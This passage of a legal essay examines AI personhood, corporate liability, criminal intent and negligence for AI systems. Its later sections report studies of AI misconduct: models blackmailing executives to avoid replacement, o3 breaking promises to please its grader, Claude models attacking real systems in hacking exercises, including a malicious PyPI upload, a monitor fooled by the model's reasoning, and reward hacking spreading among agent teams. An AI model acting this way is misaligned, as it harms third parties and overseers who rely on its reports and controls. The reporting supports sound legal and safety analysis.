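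The International Tin Council is a historical example of how legal personhood can leave creditors unpaid. A group of governments set up the council to keep the price of tin stable. It ran out of money in 1985, owing its creditors enormous sums. The creditors sued the governments, but the English courts held that the council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts. A company could try to avoid debts in the same way by having an AI subsidiary take them on.

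Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, calls the idea of robot rights a "smoke screen". On this view, the right comparison is with corporate rights, which have strengthened business at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. Rights for machines would therefore benefit the machines' owners.

Recent lawsuits give this suspicion some support. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describes a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words as speech, and that product liability law didn't apply because the chatbot was a service. The judge accepted neither argument. OpenAI also invoked free speech in another suicide case, while maintaining that it offers ChatGPT "as is" with no promise of accuracy. Even without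 AI personhood, companies are already asking for a speaker's protections without accepting a speaker's responsibility.

Supporters of the AIC reply that it does only what every limited company does. The local news site Spotlight Delaware quotes one who compares it to "any limited liability company", whose owners do not automatically owe its debts. That is true, but an ordinary company has human managers, whom victims can sue for the managers' own wrongs. An AIC would replace them with an agent that has no money and cannot go to prison.

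The better reply is that a well-drafted law can leave owners liable for their own carelessness. *How to Count AIs* would make owners liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Delaware's draft also preserves liability for an owner's own conduct, so a victim could still argue that the owner chose an unsuitable agent or ignored warnings, but would have to prove it. Without the AIC, a legislature could simply make the owner liable for whatever the agent does, as Gervais and Nay suggest for companies that use agents as staff.

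In 2025 the Law Commission raised the question of whether AI systems should have legal personality in England and Wales. According to the Commission, this would provide someone to hold liable where otherwise nobody would be, and might encourage innovation by separating developers from the liabilities of their systems. But that separation could also protect developers from responsibility they ought to bear. The Commission doubted that current systems were advanced enough to justify the change, but thought it worth discussing early because AI was developing so fast.

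Fictional personhood helps less with liability gaps than it appears to, because an artificial person can compensate a victim only if someone has funded it. Compulsory insurance would pay the victim without creating a legal person. The argument from incentives is stronger, but it will matter mainly when AI agents control enough property that the risk of losing it affects their behavior.

### The argument from legal coherence

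Alexander and colleagues begin their case for legal identity with the law, whereas such cases usually begin with the possibility that machines might suffer. They ask which classification would let legal rules fit together without contradictions or special exceptions. Legal philosophers who agree on little else value such consistency. Ronald Dworkin held that law should speak with one voice, and Joseph Raz that contradictory rules cannot guide anybody's behaviour.

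By this test, current AI systems should remain objects in law. Courts can decide cases about a chatbot's output by asking what the company or the user did, even though it is awkward to deny that a chatbot speaks when it plainly produces sentences. The hard part of such cases is balancing protection with innovation, and calling the chatbot a person would not make that easier.

Copyright law is under more strain. Only a person can own a copyright. When a monkey took a photograph of itself with a photographer's camera, the Wikimedia Foundation argued that the photographer had no copyright because the monkey had created the picture, and that the monkey couldn't have one either. AI raises a similar problem. American law can permit someone to use a protected work if they transform it into something new, and in June 2025 the judge in Bartz v. Anthropic compared Claude's learning to that of a human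 author. It would be odd for the law to treat a system as enough of an author to transform a book but not enough of one to own the result.

Alexander and colleagues think the law can tolerate this. The judge's decision concerned how Anthropic had used the books, and the remark was not part of it. Courts can also ask whether the new use differs from the original one without deciding whether the machine was creative. Treating today's systems as persons would cause more contradictions than it would remove.

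They expect this to change if engineers build machines that resemble people in both ability and appearance, and that remain distinct individuals over time. Such robots might work as servants or live with people as companions. Some owners will want to leave them money, marry them or set them free, and the law doesn't let anyone do these things with an object. The three possible classifications would give different results:

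| | If the robot is an object | If a company holds its rights | If the robot has legal identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | It cannot inherit, though a trust could pay for its upkeep | The company inherits, and its owners control the money | It inherits for itself |
| Marriage | It cannot marry | A company cannot marry | It could marry if family law allowed |
| Servitude | Someone owns it, and if they give it up, anyone may claim it | The company's owners can still sell or dissolve the company | Nobody may own it |

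Alexander and colleagues think fictional personhood would not last as a solution because, as the middle column shows, it would leave the company's owners in charge of the robot's money and freedom. They tentatively conclude that the most coherent law would keep treating most AI systems as objects and give legal identity to a small class of very advanced ones.

Of these examples, inheritance supports personhood least, because Americans can already leave money in trust for a pet without making the pet a legal person. A registrar can also refuse to marry someone to a robot without contradicting any other rule. Servitude is a much harder case, because if a machine did everything a free worker does and asked to leave, a legal system that forbids slavery would need a reason to let the machine's owner keep it.

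One possible explanation is that the machine lacks whatever makes slavery wrong for humans. Whether it does is a fact about the machine, which courts can't establish by appealing to coherence. Coherence requires them to treat like cases alike, but they need other grounds for deciding which cases are alike. Alexander and colleagues try to avoid assumptions about machine welfare, but legal identity depends on what a being is, so someone will eventually have to find out what the machine is.

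### Why not something in between?

A legislature might prefer a compromise in which a machine is partly property and partly a person. Alexander and colleagues reject this, citing slavery. Slave states treated enslaved people as persons for some purposes and as property for others, and the contradictions became extreme and ended in war. Another example is "civil death", an old punishment, no longer allowed in modern law, that took away even the right to life from someone who was plainly still a person.

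In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), Forrest, a former US federal judge, points out that legal personhood has always had gradations, with some people holding more rights than others. That is historically accurate, but later generations abolished many of those gradations as unjust, such as the inferior status of married women, so they make poor models for a new law.

Childhood is a better precedent for Forrest's side. A child has the same right to life as an adult, but cannot vote or sign most contracts. So the choice between person and object may be all or nothing for fundamental rights but allow degrees in everything else. A legislature could recognise a machine as a person and still withhold the powers that would make it dangerous.

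### The wrong kind of consciousness

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes the fullest recent case against both kinds of personhood. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They argue that the law recognises humans as persons because each is a single conscious subject who lasts over time and can have good or bad experiences. In their view, an AI system would have to meet the same condition.

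They think current neural networks are probably not conscious at all, because of how engineers build them. But even if a language model had some experience, they argue, it would be the wrong kind. The same model answers huge numbers of people at once, and it increasingly works as a swarm of agents that start and stop as needed. Nothing in this arrangement corresponds to one individual with a life that could go well or badly.

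The counting problem recurs here and is more damaging than it was for the A-corp, a fictional person whose charter can set its boundaries anywhere. Legal identity has to follow boundaries that already exist, and a court that wanted to recognise Claude would not know whether to recognise the model, each running copy or each conversation.

Alexander and colleagues can accept all of this for present systems, since they would recognise only machines that are distinct individuals. The disagreement is about what to do if such machines become possible. Hoel and Aguirre want developers to avoid the problem by building "qualiaphobic" networks, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If this worked, people could refuse rights to AI systems without wronging anyone.

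Hoel and Aguirre's proposal requires knowing which designs cannot be conscious, and scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. In *Talk for Notre Dame, November 19* (2019), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel predicted that people would build machines whose moral status was uncertain. He argued that if people give rights to machines that don't deserve them, they will sometimes sacrifice human lives for "empty shells", and if they refuse rights to machines that do deserve them, they will commit the equivalent of slavery and murder. The proposal is sensible even if the science stays uncertain, because a design that makes consciousness less likely reduces the second risk without increasing the first, though it doesn't help if somebody builds a potentially conscious machine anyway.

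### Losing control

Hoel and Aguirre's other main objection is that rights for AI systems would weaken human control. Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that rights exist to protect their holders from control by others and give them power to act. Voting is the clearest example. A developer can make as many copies of an AI system as its computers can run, so if each copy had a vote, a million copies made overnight could outvote a large city.

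Few people propose giving AI systems the vote, and legal personhood doesn't require it, since children are legal persons who can't vote. Hoel responds that smaller rights would lead to larger ones. Unlike a company, an AI system can argue for its own better treatment, and people sympathise with AI systems far more easily than with companies.

He thinks machine corporations would speed this up, because American companies have gradually acquired many of the rights of people, including the right to spend money on elections. An AI system that ran a company could use all of those rights. Delaware's draft doesn't rule this out. Under the draft, an AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking, and its manager conducts its business, so an AIC set up for political campaigning could presumably let an AI agent decide which candidates to support. A legislature could prevent that particular problem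 by adding one sentence to forbid it.

Hoel's wider prediction is harder to judge because it is political. Alexander and colleagues have a good legal argument that extra rights cannot turn a fictional person into a real one, but voters who had dealt for years with companies that talk and bargain might not care much where the rights came from.

The most urgent worry about control is that rights could make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, have all warned of this. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that American law already balances one person's rights against the safety of others. They distinguish deletion, which would permanently destroy a machine person, from suspension, which stores its state so that someone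 can restart it. The law might well restrict deletion, but they find that it would permit suspension in almost every situation where safety was at stake, and that lawmakers could require a switch for this purpose, along with regular safety reviews.

This answers the legal objection fairly well, since a state that may quarantine a human being can surely pause a machine that loses only time. But if no reviewer ever judged the machine safe, the suspension would become permanent, which for the machine would differ little from deletion. The procedure would also have to be quick. The agents did a great deal within days in July 2026, so an official would have to be able to suspend a system first and hold the hearing afterwards.

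A legal right to use the shutdown switch also doesn't ensure that the switch works. Carey's experiments with faulty machines showed how a system can avoid or misread a shutdown order, and that danger is the same whether the law treats the system as a person or a thing. Alexander and Simon describe their proposal as a plan B in case a ban on machines that would deserve rights fails, and they do not recommend building such machines.

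### States that refuse personhood

Some American states have already barred AI from legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded the same things from its legal definition of "person" in 2023. Utah's H.B. 249, from 2024, prohibits the state's government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, and its list also covers plants, land, bodies of water and weather. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with such prohibitions as of 2026.

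The lists suggest that legislators had rivers and animals in mind at least as much as computers. The laws clearly stop a state court from giving an AI system legal identity, but this has little practical effect for now, since hardly anyone thinks current systems qualify. A later legislature could repeal the laws.

Whether these laws would stop machine corporations is much less clear. The legal person in an AIC or an A-corp is the company, which humans own, and states with these laws still recognise companies. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reports on a 2023 article in *Science* that found several states' existing business laws do not clearly prevent an AI system from running a company. American states also normally recognise companies formed in other states, so a customer in Utah could deal with a Delaware AIC despite H.B. 249.

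A state that wanted to prevent this would have to change its company law, not its definition of a person. Delaware already requires the directors of ordinary corporations to be human. Extending that rule to every kind of business would come close to Hoel and Aguirre's recommendation that a human should control every AI system and that courts should be able to read the records of its decisions. A human director could still approve whatever the AI system suggested, but a victim could at least sue the director for doing so.

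## Can a machine's goals count as intention?

A victim who finds a human director to sue may still lose, because many legal wrongs require proof of what somebody intended, knew or risked. The views in the last four sections differ on whether a court can treat a goal pursued by the AI system that did the damage as a state of mind, and on whose state of mind it would be.

### Intention, knowledge and recklessness

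In English criminal law, a person intends a result if they aim to bring it about. Under R v Woollin (1998), a jury may also find intention if the person knew the result was virtually certain. Someone who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo intends to kill the crew, even if he would be glad if they survived.

Knowledge usually concerns facts. The Law Commission gives the example of perjury, where the prosecution must prove that the witness knew a statement was false or believed it was not true. Courts can treat a person as knowing something if that person suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out.

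Recklessness, unlike carelessness, usually means being aware of a risk and unreasonably deciding to take it. The leading case is R v G (2003), in which two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and did about £1 million of damage. They had expected the fire to burn itself out. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because they had not been aware of the risk to the building, however obvious it would have been to an adult.

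### Two readings of a machine's goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. This approach, which he called the intentional stance, requires no knowledge of the program. Dennett thought that anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict this way has beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters. On this view, "the agent wanted a passing score" is true if people can use it to reliably predict what the agent will do.

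On the other reading, a goal is a state inside the system that causes its behaviour. An engineer could in principle change the behaviour by finding that state and altering it. Neither reading requires the system to be conscious.

Different goals can produce the same conduct. One agent might write honest reports because it aims to be honest, and another because it expects someone to check. Their reports would be identical until the checking stopped. In contract cases, courts can often ignore this difference because they tend to judge people by how their words and conduct look to others. The difference usually matters in criminal cases, where courts have to determine what the accused was actually thinking.

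### The company that misled its investors

The Law Commission's example of a company whose AI system learns to lie to investors falls under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which carries up to ten years in prison. A prosecutor has to prove that the accused knew a statement was false or misleading in an important respect, or was reckless about whether it was. The prosecutor must also prove that the accused intended the statement to influence somebody's investment decision, or was reckless about whether it might. Dishonestly hiding important facts can take the place of the false statement.

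The influence element is easy to prove here, because the company set up the system to win investors. It is harder to prove that the company knew the statements were false, because even assuming it "made" the statements its system sent, no employee read them. The company could still count as knowing if somebody had suspected the lies and chosen not to look, but automating the letters doesn't prove this, since a company may do so simply to save money.

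Recklessness depends on what the company was aware of and how reasonably it acted. Suppose the system sends 10,000 messages a month, and consider three versions of the story:

- Before launch the company checks 2,000 trial messages and finds nothing false. The system learns to lie later. Nobody was aware of a serious risk, so the managers are in much the same position as the boys in R v G.
- The check finds four false messages in 2,000. The head of investor relations reads the result and launches anyway. At that rate she should expect 10,000 × 4/2,000 = 20 false messages a month. She was aware of the risk, so the argument is about whether taking it was reasonable, given what checking would have cost and how often human sales staff get things wrong.
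- An investor sends her one of the false messages and complains, and she leaves the system running unchanged. The case for recklessness is now strong, but only for messages sent after the complaint.

The Law Commission thought awareness might be hard to prove because a system that learns can develop a fault nobody foresaw. It is probably easier to prove now than it was in 2025. Section 89 requires awareness that a statement may be false, but not of why, and few managers could now deny knowing that AI systems produce falsehoods. A jury would find it harder to decide whether running the system without checks was unreasonable.

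### Finding the company's state of mind

To convict the company, the prosecutor must find a human being whose state of mind counts as the company's. English courts traditionally counted only the company's "directing mind and will", which meant its directors and a few other senior people. In Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass (1972), a shop charged more for washing powder than its poster advertised. Tesco escaped conviction because the store manager at fault was too junior to be part of the company's directing mind.

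The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed this test for economic crimes from 26 December 2023, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If a senior manager committed such a crime while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the company was guilty too. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since extended the rule to every offence. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that the section came into force on 29 June 2026 and that having a good compliance programme is no defence. According to Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a senior manager is anyone with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or deciding how to manage them, so real influence matters more than job title.

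The head of investor relations would probably qualify as a senior manager. In the second and third versions of the story, any recklessness on her part would now also be attributed to the company, whereas under the old test she might have been too junior. The new rule does not cover the first version, because a senior manager must personally commit the offence, and the AI system cannot commit one even if it does everything a senior manager used to do. A company can therefore lower its risk of prosecution by replacing the manager with software, which is the kind of loophole Ayres and Balkin want to close.

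Broader rules have the same gap, because they also require a person to have committed the crime. British companies can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery or fraud only if an employee or someone else connected with them committed it. American federal courts can convict a company of a crime only if an employee committed it, though that employee can be of any rank.

Parliament could fill the gap by making it an offence to fail to prevent an AI system from doing what would be a crime if a person did it. Companies that took reasonable precautions would have a defence. A court could apply such a law using only the intentional stance. It would ask whether the system behaved as a person trying to deceive investors would, perhaps using factors like Gervais and Nay's, and then what the company had done to prevent this. Others doubt that criminal law needs changing yet. The Law Commission cites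 the legal scholar Mark Dsouza, who thinks it can cope with AI at least in the medium term.

### Looking for a goal that causes behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 AI models simple office tasks at a fictional company, with access to its email and some sensitive information. Anthropic then told them that the company was going to replace them, or that its aims had changed and now conflicted with theirs. Some models blackmailed executives or leaked secrets to competitors, even when their instructions expressly forbade it.

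The models are old now, but the test still illustrates the problem well. The blackmail fits Russell's argument that a machine with a fixed objective has reason to resist replacement. But the models may instead have been continuing a story in which blackmail looked like the obvious next scene. Their behavior could not show which explanation was right.

A better method is to change what a model believes and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. They tested whether training had taught the model to seek high scores from its grader, the automatic process that evaluates its work, rather than do what its users and developers wanted.

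The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents never showed a model acting on these beliefs, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

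| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four stages of training. As training went on, the model increasingly favored the grader's preferences over those of users and leadership, while the balance between users and leadership changed comparatively little.

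This is fairly good evidence for a goal in the causal sense. If "it wants to please the grader" only summarised past behaviour, we would have no reason to expect the model to change sides when its beliefs about the grader changed. Dennett could rightly reply that the intentional stance predicts exactly that, but here the prediction succeeds because something in the model responds to what it believes the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

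The experiment cannot show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. This distinction seldom matters in criminal law, since a burglar who steals to pay a debt still intends to steal. The more important limits are that the results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and that the versions tested had no safety training. The results therefore do not show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. Teaching the model false beliefs may also have changed it in ways the researchers did not detect.

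### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described its own models' behaviour as reckless. Four Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target's computers. The instructions did not specify which systems were in bounds. They stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

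In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database. Early on, the model had written that PyPI's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". In the next step, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, decided that the internet was probably simulated, and carried on.

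To investigate how far the model had discounted the evidence, Anthropic showed each piece on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning about 1% of the time.

The investigators also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, and edited what it saw. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went outside its permitted environment in roughly 45% of runs with or without those signs. It stopped using its original route only when it was told unambiguously that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

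Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, wrote that the company's users were real, and attacked anyway. When investigators later questioned it at points during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. More evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

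An unreleased research model did at least check whether the internet was real, though it drew the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. That may have been luck, since it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried several times to abandon an impossible task, but the command to do so did not work.

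Anthropic's first account of three of these incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed them mainly to operational failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September the company withdrew that claim, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 record. When the investigators removed the model's written reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50%. With the reasoning included, the monitor had treated the actions as having no real consequences. A judge who treated such reasoning as a direct record of the system's thoughts could make the same mistake. It is safer to treat it like a suspect's account, which may be true but needs checking against what the suspect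 did.

### Whether this is recklessness in law

Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The legal test also requires awareness of the risk, and it applies only to persons. Asking whether a human with the same record would meet the test is still useful, because a court would do roughly that if the law attributed an AI system's state of mind to a company.

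A person who behaved as Mythos 5 did would find it hard to defend the risk as reasonable, because even a small chance of attacking strangers is too much to accept for an exercise. In one rerun, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% when challenged.

Awareness of the risk is harder to prove. The early remarks about the real internet suggest that the model had noticed the risk and found reasons to dismiss it. Dismissing a risk has not always protected defendants in English courts. In R v Parker (1977), a man who smashed a public telephone in a temper was guilty even though he said he had not thought about the damage, because he had closed his mind to an obvious risk.

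The defence would point to timing. When investigators interrupted reruns soon after the model had settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged possible real-world harm. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand steps later, the figure was close to zero. The accused normally has to be reckless at the time of the harmful act, so a jury would have to decide whether the model's early awareness carried over to publication or whether the model had by then reasoned its way into a sincere mistake.

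Opus 4.7 would have a better defence. The basic English hacking offence, in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, requires the intruder to know that the access is unauthorised, so someone who carelessly assumes they have permission does not commit it. Conduct that Anthropic reasonably calls reckless might therefore not be a crime even if a human did it.

That leaves the people who built and tested the models. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both problems before. It also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is impossible. The version without that training did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks removing that training was a mistake. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need to show that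 a senior manager had seen a risk of break-ins like these and unreasonably accepted it. A small drop in a test score is weak evidence of that, especially when the instructions described an exercise cut off from the internet.

### What each view needs to be true

The view that existing law is enough depends least on what goes on inside the machine. Ayres and Balkin's presumption that a program intends the foreseeable results of its acts would work even if talk of machine goals were only a useful way to describe behavior. But the view does depend on human fault being provable often enough, or on legislatures being willing to stop requiring it. The first version of the investor story is a case where existing law is not enough, at least in criminal law.

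O'Keefe and colleagues require more of the machine, because a duty placed on an AI agent is useful only if the agent follows the law when nobody is checking. Opus 4.7's response to the notice forbidding access is encouraging. The late version of o3 is worrying. It kept its promises 91% of the time when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, but 13% of the time when it thought the grader rewarded finishing the task, so it was following what it thought would be rewarded rather than the rule itself.

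Russell's red lines avoid the question of intention, but evidence from Mythos 5 raises a problem for his design for safer machines. An assistance-game machine accepts correction because it weighs new information fairly. Mythos 5 was not built that way, but it shows that a trained system can be given plenty of evidence and interpret nearly all of it in favour of finishing its task. Russell's design depends on engineers being able to train that bias out. Anthropic's newer models suggest some progress. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

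Fictional personhood requires only that the prospect of losing money changes an AI system's behaviour. Legal identity may require a being with experiences of its own. None of these experiments tests for that, and a goal can cause behaviour in a system that feels nothing.

Repeating Højmark and colleagues' experiment on finished models that have had safety training, using tasks that last for days, would help decide between these views. If the grader's influence largely disappeared, legal duties for agents would look more practical. If it persisted, that would strengthen the case for red lines and strict liability, which don't depend on the agent's motives.

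Courts would also benefit from a way to check a system's stated beliefs against its internal state. Anthropic tried this with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output indicated that they were real. But the tool can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. That evidence would be much stronger if researchers showed that such readings predict a model's next harmful act better than its written reasoning does. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has an agreement with Anthropic to examine the four incidents independently.

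## What learning does to foreseeability and causation

A victim who cannot prove that anyone had a guilty mind can still sue for negligence, which requires carelessness rather than intent. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Courts developed these tests for conduct whose results were fairly predictable, but a system that learns may do things its makers never chose, for reasons nobody can discover afterwards.

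### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) gave the classic argument that such machines leave nobody to hold responsible. He assumes that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine has this control at first and passes it to the operator through a manual that describes how the machine will behave. For example, someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

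Machines that keep learning after the sale don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents did not tell it to. The manufacturer can't just remove such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over these machines to be responsible for everything they do. He doesn't expect society to give them up, because simpler machines can't do the same work.

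One reply to Matthias is that the manufacturer controlled the robot's design and sale, even though it could not control the gallop. It chose to sell families a robot that could change its own gait, and it could have limited the robot's speed. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote about lifts that learn, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings. In another footnote he dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will. This is his weakest step as an account of the law, because a company can be liable for a risk it knew only as a rate, such as the chance that a bottle will burst.

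Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, adds that negligence law already deals with unpredictability, since the maker of an ordinary car cannot foresee every way it might malfunction. Herbosch argues that scholars exaggerate how different AI is, and that the real difficulties come from very complex systems and from systems whose benefits go largely to people who did not pay for them.

Matthias's argument works better for blame than for compensation. He treats moral and legal responsibility together, but strict liability separates them, as when a dog's owner pays for a bite without having done anything wrong. It may well be unfair to blame the manufacturer for the gallop, but that does not show that the child's family should pay the hospital bill.

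### When the learning happens

Matthias was mainly worried about machines that adjust themselves while they work, like a lift system that sends idle lifts to the 34th floor during a week-long conference there. Most language models don't learn this way, because their developers fix the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, before releasing it. But a model's behaviour can still change after release, so it matters when the learning happened.

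If a model learns something in training, the developer can test for it before anyone else uses the model. After release, the developer may retrain the model and send out an update, or a customer may train it further for a particular job. Earlier tests are weak evidence of how the new version will behave, but whoever retrained it can test it again.

A model's behavior can also change in use without retraining. It may save notes from one task and read them during the next, or copy what other agents do, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An engineer who inspected the weights afterwards would find them unchanged since release.

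### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how far contact with other agents can change a model's behavior while the model itself stays the same. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

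Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work, which labelled code as "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These teams were working live, so some of the difference may come from problems that would have tempted everyone. In a cleaner test, Vaid planted the cheats in the record:

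| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | With one accepted cheat | With three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Catching cheats deterred other agents less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did when it was already marked as accepted.

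Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the cheating did not always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% compared with 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

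The results show that a developer who tests agents one at a time may learn very little about how they will behave together. A company that now runs agents in teams will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen bad behaviour spreading among them. The results don't show that it will spread through every group of agents, because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

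The experiments also weaken Matthias's claim that control passes from the designer to the environment. Control did pass to the environment in Vaid's teams, but somebody had designed that environment too. A single sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat while working alone. It told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and a court could reasonably ask who wrote it.

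### The robot and the infant

The Law Commission tests negligence law on a hypothetical household robot that cleans and does small repairs without supervision. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, followed every applicable standard, and ran an enormous number of tests without an injury. One of the robots then injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody knows why. It may have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or worked out that the home would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

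The family has to show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's breach of duty, not just that it would not have happened without the robot. Suppose the maker carelessly skipped a test with crawling infants. The test might have exposed a tendency to mistake infants for rubbish, but it might not have exposed a plan to keep the floor clean. Unless the family can find out which of these led to the injury, they may be unable to prove that skipping the test made any difference.

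The maker could also argue that the robot's unpredicted decision was an intervening cause, which broke the causal chain between the maker's conduct and the harm. This argument looks weak, because an intervening cause has to be unconnected with what the defendant did, and the maker built this robot to make its own decisions in people's homes. California has largely closed off the argument by statute. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a defence in itself. The maker would have a better case if the owner had disabled the robot's sensors, or if another company's agent had sent it false information.

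Foreseeability is easier for the family to prove than it first appears, because the law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how harm will happen. The maker can say that no test ever produced such an injury, but even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and a robot that moves around the same floor as an infant might obviously hurt the child somehow.

The Law Commission sees a problem with this answer. If a company should always expect the unexpected from a system that learns, then perhaps every harm the system causes is foreseeable. The foreseeability test would then no longer separate cases where the company should pay from cases where it shouldn't.

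In the robot case, the question of breach limits the makers' liability. A company has to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, but it does not have to prevent all such harm. If the makers did everything a reasonable company would have done, they broke no duty, and the family's claim fails even though the harm was foreseeable.

### What a reasonable company would spend

Suppose the robots injure someone once in every 10 million tasks and carry out 500 million tasks a year. That makes 50 injuries. If each causes $200,000 of harm, the annual loss is

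50 × $200,000 = $10 million.

A better sensor would halve the injuries, preventing $5 million of harm a year, but it would cost $15 million a year. Leaving it out is therefore not negligent under the cost-benefit test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. English judges weigh similar factors less mechanically, and might expect more of a company whose product can hurt infants. But if leaving out the sensor was reasonable, the 50 victims would be compensated only under strict liability.

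Strict liability would not make the company buy the sensor, because the sensor costs $15 million and would reduce the company's $10 million liability by only $5 million. It would move the loss from 50 families to the company, which could recover it by charging customers two cents more per task. It would also give the company a reason to look for a cheaper sensor. Negligence law gives it little reason to do so, because a court can hardly call a company careless for not installing a sensor that hasn't been invented.

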